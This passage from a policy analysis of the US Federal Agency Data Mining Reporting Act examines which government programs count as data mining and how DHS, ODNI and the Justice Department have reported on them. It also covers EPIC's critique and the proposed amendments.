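That threshold may be too low to solve the problem, since investigators rarely have enough evidence for a warrant when they begin. But the burden would be much smaller if agencies reported on tools instead of searches, as they already do under the Act for pattern-based programs. An agency could describe a dossier-building system, including its data sources and rules of use, without naming anyone the agency had looked up.

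### Applying the definition

A query to a data broker about a suspect clearly falls outside the Act, even though the government pays for the data, because it starts from a specific person. If an agency regularly asked the same broker for everyone who had rented a truck and bought large amounts of fertilizer, those searches would probably count as data mining.

Watchlist matching also falls outside the Act's definition, although it can involve every passenger on every flight. In 2007 the DHS Privacy Office left out a system for vetting airline crews because it only matched names. Under the plan published that year, the passenger-screening program Secure Flight would work in much the same way, without commercial data or risk scores. A program can also keep some travelers' records for decades without counting as data mining. Under the Secure Flight plan, the government would keep records for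 seven days after travel if a passenger did not match the list, seven years for a possible match and 99 years for a confirmed one.

#### The Automated Targeting System

Risk assessments of travelers are harder to classify. Leahy described the Automated Targeting System as a data-mining program that secretly assigned "so-called terror scores" to law-abiding Americans. Carafano did not think it was data mining and compared it to a police officer on patrol who watches for behavior that is out of place. But his comparison suggests that the system does count under the Act, because the officer starts with a pattern rather than a name.

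In July 2007, under the negotiators' definition, the DHS Privacy Office counted the system's cargo modules as data mining but not its passenger module. It explained that searches triggered by a specific person's identifier did not qualify, and that the module assessed travelers with rules drawn from human intelligence. In December 2008, under the Act, it counted the passenger module too. The office wrote that this module compares travelers with watchlists, criminal records and warrants, but also with patterns of suspicious activity from past investigations, and can pick out someone law enforcement has never had reason to notice. It also wrote that the passenger module, unlike the cargo modules, does not use a score. Leahy was therefore right about the classification but apparently wrong about the scores, at least as the system worked in 2008.

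The office's reading of the exclusion for searches that use a person's identifiers may explain the change better than the new definition does, because both versions of the definition contain that exclusion. In 2008 the office wrote that the Act leaves out activities that use *only* identifiers or similar terms. The word "only" is not in the statute, but the reading is sensible because an agency could otherwise exempt a large pattern-based program by adding a watchlist check.

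#### ADVISE and DataSphere

ADVISE was a set of DHS software tools that displayed links between people, places and events. In 2007 the Privacy Office said ADVISE might or might not be data mining "depending on the data loaded into the system." By then DHS had paused work on the program until the office finished its privacy reviews, and DHS later shut it down.

EPIC treats that statement as a mistake similar to one made by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In 2010 ODNI said that it did not have to report DataSphere, a tool for finding unknown terrorist relationships. ODNI reasoned, as EPIC quotes it, that the data set consisted entirely of terrorism information, so searches would "begin with known identifiers." EPIC agrees that DataSphere was exempt, because users started from known identities, but objects to ODNI's reasoning. If the contents of a database could make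 a search subject-based, agencies could exempt almost any collection of records about people.

EPIC is right about DataSphere, because condition four concerns what an analyst uses to retrieve information, not what else is in the database. But the comparison with ADVISE looks unfair. The 2007 DHS report used the negotiators' definition, under which the source of the data mattered, so the same tool could qualify as data mining with one data set and not with another. Under the 2007 Act, whether the tool qualified would depend mainly on how analysts used it.

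ODNI said it was considering pattern-based functions for later stages of DataSphere. The Act requires agencies to report data mining they are developing as well as data mining they use, so EPIC thinks ODNI arguably had to report the program if it really planned those functions. In 2011 ODNI said it had not developed them and had discontinued DataSphere.

#### Catalyst and Mercury

ODNI also exempted Catalyst, a program for analyzing information held by different agencies, because it had no "pattern-matching functionality." EPIC objects that pattern matching is only one technique. The statute supports this objection, since it covers "other analyses" and anomalies as well as patterns. But this does not prove that ODNI had to report Catalyst, because EPIC does not identify any other pattern-based analysis that the program performed, and ODNI may have been using "pattern-matching" loosely.

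The disagreement over Mercury is more substantial. This research program tried to detect changes in communications that precede events such as terrorist activity. In 2016 and 2017, ODNI said that Mercury was not data mining under the statute because it "does not generate individuals' identities." EPIC replies that the Act covers patterns that indicate crime, and that ODNI invented the requirement that a program identify individuals.

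The best argument for ODNI is based on the phrase "on the part of any individual or individuals," which EPIC's summary of the rule leaves out. The phrase could mean that to count as data mining, a program must look for the conduct of particular people, not just warn that something is about to happen. EPIC doubts that ODNI had this reading in mind. ODNI used the same reasoning to exempt a video-analysis program in 2017 and 2018, then formally reported the program in 2019 with few changes to its description.

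The definition more naturally requires that individuals be responsible for the activity, not that the software name them. People carry out terrorist attacks, so a pattern that predicts one indicates activity by individuals. DHS's practice supports this reading, because it reported a freight system designed to hold no personal information. EPIC therefore seems to have the better argument on Mercury, at least for the part of the program that looked for signs of terrorism. Searching for signs of events that are neither terrorism nor crime would not count as data mining under any reading.

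EPIC also wants Congress to add examples, technical background and more defined terms to the Act. A sentence stating that a program can count as data mining without identifying anyone would have settled the dispute over Mercury.

#### Free posts and pooled records

No agency position settles the last two cases, so the answers are inferences from the statute. An agency might use AI to search public social-media posts for signs of planned violence. If anyone can read the posts for free, they are not a "database," and a program that searches only those posts falls outside the Act. Posts visible only to a user's friends would not qualify for this exemption. Paying a company to collect public posts might make no difference, because the exemption depends on whether the public can get the information for free, not on whether the agency did. But if the agency combined the posts with travel records,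 the program would fall under the Act as DHS reads it.

The second case is the pooling of federal records. An executive order of March 2025 calls for stopping waste, fraud and abuse by "eliminating information silos," the separate stores of data that agencies keep. EPIC cites it as one of several orders meant to consolidate government information, and says the administration is gathering records from government and commercial sources into one searchable database for use against immigrants and political opponents.

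Merging records is not in itself a query, search or analysis, so merging alone would not require a report. Officials also would not have to report looking up named people, or searching the combined records solely for fraud in government programs, however much personal information that search used. A pattern-based program that looked for both benefit fraud and other crimes would count as data mining, because its purpose would not be "solely" to detect fraud.

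Whether the Act covers an immigration enforcement program could depend on which violation the program looks for. Overstaying a visa is ordinarily a civil violation, so a program that looked only for overstays might not be seeking "criminal activity." Crossing the border illegally is a crime, so an agency would probably have to report a program that searched the same records for patterns of illegal entry.

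## What agencies must report, and what they have reported

Once an agency decides that a program is data mining under the 2007 Act, the agency's head must report on it to Congress. The agency's privacy officer, if it has one, must help produce the report. At DHS, the privacy officer's staff write it, and program managers do not decide alone what it covers. The DHS Privacy Office says its staff look for data mining by reading budget requests and a short privacy form that managers complete for computer systems awaiting security approval.

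The U.S. Code requires agencies to make the report public, except for an annex containing classified information and the other sensitive material that the March 2007 compromise let them withhold. Ten congressional committees may see the annex "as appropriate." They are the committees in each chamber for homeland security, the judiciary, intelligence, appropriations, and banking or financial services.

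An agency does not have to tell the public that it sent an annex. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it put everything in an annex, does no data mining, or ignored the law.

The first reports were due on January 30, 2008 (180 days after August 3, 2007), with updates at least once a year after that. DHS sent a brief letter on February 11 and a full report in December. ODNI's first report, *Data mining report* (2008), is dated February 15. The Act sets no penalty for a late, thin or missing report.

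### One program, seven items

The Act lists seven items that a report must cover for each data-mining activity. The table applies them to DARTTS, one program in DHS's December 2008 report. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs DARTTS, which looks for anomalies in trade records.

| The Act requires | The DARTTS entry includes | The entry omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thorough description of the activity, its goals and, where appropriate, target dates for deployment | Leads on money laundering, smuggling and trade fraud; a plan to move the system onto ICE's network | A date for the move |
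| A thorough description of the technology, including the basis for deciding that a pattern indicates terrorism or crime | Commercial software that compares US and foreign trade figures, checks unit prices and analyzes financial reports | How unusual a transaction must be to stand out |
| A thorough description of the data sources | Customs and export forms, foreign trade records, and reports of large cash payments and suspicious transactions | The partner countries' names; the number of people in the data |
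| An assessment of efficacy, meaning whether the activity provides accurate information that is valuable for its goals | "Several" referrals and prosecutions; one large case | How many anomalies investigators checked, and how many were innocent |
| An assessment of the impact on privacy and civil liberties, including actions that affect people's rights | No automated decisions; investigators verify every result before acting on it | How closely investigators examine people before clearing them |
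| A list and analysis of the laws that govern the information | Statutes on smuggling, money laundering, trade secrets and privacy | Any real analysis of how they limit the program |
| A thorough discussion of policies to protect privacy and due process, keep information accurate and complete, and prevent harm from errors | Passwords, activity logs, ten-year retention, and a route for correction requests | What reviews of the logs have found |

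The entry is most informative about data. It lists the forms that importers and exporters fill in and the personal details in each source, including Social Security and bank account numbers. It also discloses a weakness that Congress could have asked ICE to fix. The Treasury Department's financial crimes office sends ICE corrections to its records, but ICE receives no corrections to trade data. Investigators must check the original record before acting, which limits the harm, but an uncorrected error could still draw their attention to an innocent trader.

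The entry is much weaker on efficacy. The Privacy Office wrote that DARTTS had helped ICE stop a scheme that moved several billion dollars' worth of euros from Colombia to the United States, and that the case led to two multimillion-dollar seizures. That is good evidence that the system can find a real crime. But readers cannot tell how many anomalies investigators checked to find it, so they cannot weigh the benefit against the intrusion on everyone else.

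The same report summarizes a public workshop that the Privacy Office held in July 2008, where panelists called validation essential and said agencies must minimize false positives. None of the report's three program entries gives a false-positive rate. For cargo screening, the office wrote that physical searches had "regularly corroborated" the system's identification of suspicious cargo, but it did not say how often they failed to do so.

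The report did give Congress some advance notice of Customs and Border Protection's plans to develop machine learning for cargo screening between fiscal years 2009 and 2012. The agency had not yet chosen its tools, so Congress could have questioned the plans before the agency settled them, as Feingold had wanted.

### EPIC's review of 29 reports

The broadest review of the reports is *Closing the Data Mines*, published on November 6, 2025, by EPIC, an advocacy group. The paper argues for amending the Act. EPIC (2025) compared 29 reports that intelligence and law enforcement agencies had made available, most of them from DHS and ODNI, with the seven required items. The paper gives examples and rough counts but does not score each report.

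EPIC found that DHS reports regularly exceed 60 pages, while a typical ODNI report has around ten. Price (2016), in *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Releases 2015 Data Mining Report to Congress*, lists one DHS report at 62 pages. This comparison is rough because each DHS report covers several large agencies. But ODNI's entries also shrank, from a page or more per program in some early reports to a paragraph or two in many later ones.

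At least five ODNI reports, those for 2010, 2011, 2013, 2016 and 2017, do not discuss efficacy. EPIC treats this as a failure to meet the Act's requirements, but the Act required an efficacy assessment only if ODNI had a program it was obliged to report. ODNI believed it had none in those years. It has concluded only twice, in 2019 and 2020, that it was obliged to report an active program. It described other programs voluntarily, because they might become data mining later or "in the interest of transparency." If ODNI was wrong about even one program in those five years, as EPIC plausibly argues about the Mercury research program, it left out a required assessment.

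A smaller problem is that EPIC says ODNI did not discuss data sources in 2010 and 2011, but lists ODNI's 2011 report among those that name the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a source. These statements are hard to reconcile, so EPIC's counts are best read as approximate.

In 2018, ODNI reused its previous year's description of a program called CAUSE, including a typo, and added one sentence. EPIC found repetition at DHS too. Nextgov's *DHS updates on data mining* (2017) quotes the department's assurance that "no decisions about individuals are made based solely on data mining results." The department's 2008 report contains nearly the same sentence.

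An agency can reasonably repeat a rule that has not changed, but repeating evidence is worse because the annual update is supposed to show Congress how a program is doing. EPIC says that DHS's success stories tend to differ little from year to year. In its 2008 entry on DARTTS, DHS described a case. In the report for 2020 and 2021, it wrote only two sentences about the efficacy of the later version, which it called "helpful as an investigative tool" in numerous criminal investigations.

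One explanation is that agencies had few results, such as error rates, for the privacy officer to report. In a September 2011 audit, the Government Accountability Office found that policies at the DHS agencies it examined did not sufficiently require them to evaluate whether their data-mining systems worked.

DHS also refers readers to its privacy impact assessments, which a 2002 law requires for systems holding personal information. This avoids repetition, and EPIC accepts that it could be enough if the assessments were accurate, timely and detailed. But agencies do not have to update them every year. According to EPIC, ICE ran a surveillance program for almost 20 years without completing a privacy impact assessment for it.

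Some descriptions in the reports are more specific than others. In the 2020 and 2021 report, DHS explained that two airport programs, Silent Partner and Quiet Skies, may pick out a traveler whose trips match intelligence about how terrorists travel, or whose details match those of a partly identified terrorist. This tells readers roughly what draws attention without showing anyone how to avoid it. For customs programs, DHS more often referred only to "risk-based rules" drawn from intelligence.

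### Late and unpublished reports

DHS published reports regularly until 2020, when it missed a year for the first time. On June 30, 2023, EPIC requested the missing reports under the Freedom of Information Act. DHS posted a joint report for 2020 and 2021 that August and told EPIC about it in a reply dated December 28 (Department of Homeland Security, 2023).

The joint report is dated August 2022, so it apparently existed for almost a year before the public could read it. EPIC (2024) infers that DHS did not move to release it until the request arrived. The timing supports this, but DHS could also have been about to finish a slow internal review. DHS's only explanation was that the 2020 report "was not submitted as planned," and it added that it was working on reports for 2022 and 2023. Neither had appeared by November 2025, according to EPIC, which had by then filed another request.

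ODNI also fell behind the annual schedule. It covered 2021, 2022 and 2023 in one report and wrote that it had undertaken no new reportable activities in those years.

#### The Justice Department and the FBI

The Justice Department sent Congress at least two reports, in December 2008 and December 2011, although EPIC says that neither the department nor the FBI had ever published one. The Act requires an agency both to submit its report to Congress and to make it available to the public, and an agency can do the first without the second. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that posts government documents online, requested the department's latest report in August 2011. The department released the 2011 report in full, except for a classified annex, on September 25, 2014, in a letter to Aftergood from a lawyer in its Office of Information Policy (Brinkmann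 2014).

The Justice Department's report covered January 2008 to September 2009. Congress received it more than two years after that period ended, and the public waited almost three more years to see it. One program in the report, Project SeaHawk, compared ships bound for South Carolina with patterns from past smuggling and extremist cases. The department had transferred SeaHawk to DHS on September 30, 2009, so it no longer ran the program when Congress received the report.

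The report addresses all seven items for each program it describes, but its discussion of efficacy has the same weakness. For SeaHawk, the department wrote that comparing shipping records with data on terrorism convictions gave "a high degree of probability" of identifying probable offenders. Jonas and Harper thought such predictions impossible with so few past cases, and the department gave no results to support its claim. Two other entries describe teams of prosecutors and agents who look for patterns in banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The efficacy sections of these entries mostly discuss whether the data is reliable, and the department estimated the effect on privacy as "none to minimal."

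The department also summarized nine FBI initiatives that it considered outside the definition, including the identity-theft program it had reported in 2007 under the earlier law. It interpreted "predictive" as excluding programs dedicated to solving past crimes.

This report helps explain why the FBI found no reports of its own when EPIC requested them in October 2024. EPIC lost its appeal. It had objected that the FBI searched only an index of people and things under investigation, where a report to Congress would probably not appear. That criticism seems right, but the FBI may also have had no separate reports to find, because the Attorney General had reported on the FBI's programs for the whole department. So even if the FBI "never created data mining reports," as EPIC stated, Congress could still have learned about FBI data mining from the Attorney General.

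#### The Drug Enforcement Administration

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), another part of the Justice Department, would neither confirm nor deny that it had any reports. In May 2025 it told EPIC that even acknowledging them would reveal where it was or was not applying investigative resources, which could help people evade the law.

EPIC appealed in August, arguing that the DEA could not keep secret the existence of a document the law requires it to publish, and that the reports exist for oversight, not investigations. It also pointed out that the DEA had publicly described its own use of data analysis, and that the Defense Department had released parts of its 2014 data-mining report. EPIC's case was strong because a report describes an agency's tools and need not mention any investigation.

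EPIC won the appeal, which sent the request back to the DEA, where it was still pending in November 2025. The victory did not establish that any reports exist. The public part of the department's 2011 report covers programs run by the FBI and US Attorneys' Offices but none run by the DEA, so the DEA may have concluded that it had nothing to report.

Records requests are becoming a slower way to fill such gaps. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the federal office that mediates disputes over requests, covers 25 large departments and agencies. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, their full-time staff for handling requests fell by 16 percent and their backlogs grew by 27 percent.

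### Use by Congress and proposals for change

A copy of the Act that the Government Publishing Office certified in March 2026 lists no amendments since 2007, so the duty to report remained in force. But several agencies were behind on their reports or not reporting.

EPIC's paper gives no example of Congress using a report to change or end a program, as the sponsors had hoped Congress would. An advocacy group arguing that the law is worth repairing would probably mention a success, so the omission is some evidence, though not conclusive, that clear cases are rare. Committees that read a classified annex could have changed a program through a classified budget.

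The closest example predates the 2007 Act. EPIC (2023) noted in its request to DHS that the Government Accountability Office identified privacy concerns with ADVISE after DHS published its 2006 data-mining report. If the report contributed to the later shutdown of ADVISE, it did so because auditors investigated further, and the Act does not require such follow-up.

#### Enforcement

EPIC wants Congress to add an enforcement mechanism, such as restricting data-mining funds for agencies that do not report adequately. This would restore some of the pressure to report in Feingold's 2003 bill, because an agency that did not report could lose its program.

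Someone would have to decide what counts as adequate, and a strict rule could stop useful cargo screening because of a late document. A more serious problem is that the penalty would fall most easily on agencies that admit to data mining, so it would give every agency another reason to decide that its programs do not qualify. ODNI's record suggests this is a real risk.

Congress could reduce it by making agencies list the programs they considered and explain why they excluded each one. The Act does not require such explanations, but ODNI and the Justice Department have both given some. EPIC also suggests that Congress specify what each discussion must contain. A discussion of efficacy could include the number of people a program flagged, the number investigators examined, and the number they cleared.

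#### Public notice of annexes

EPIC's other main proposal would require an agency that sends an annex to say so publicly and describe the programs in it in general terms. The DEA's argument about revealing investigative resources is a stronger objection to describing the programs than to disclosing the annex, since even a general description could reveal a capability that nobody outside the government knew about. The argument has little force against disclosing that an annex exists. DHS and the CIA already do this, according to EPIC, and the Justice Department mentioned its classified annex in the 2011 report.

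Even with notice, the public could not tell whether an agency that said nothing had no data mining to report or had failed to report it. Requiring every agency to file a statement, even if only to say that it had nothing to report, would solve this and take little work.

Christopher Marcum, a former White House official for science and data policy, doubts that updating the Act would be enough to curb government data mining, citing AI and the growing practice of linking data sets. He told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the law "hasn't had any measurable effect" against mosaic effects, in which harmless pieces of data reveal something sensitive when combined. EPIC's own proposals would mostly improve disclosure, and only the possible loss of funds would directly stop an agency from running a program.
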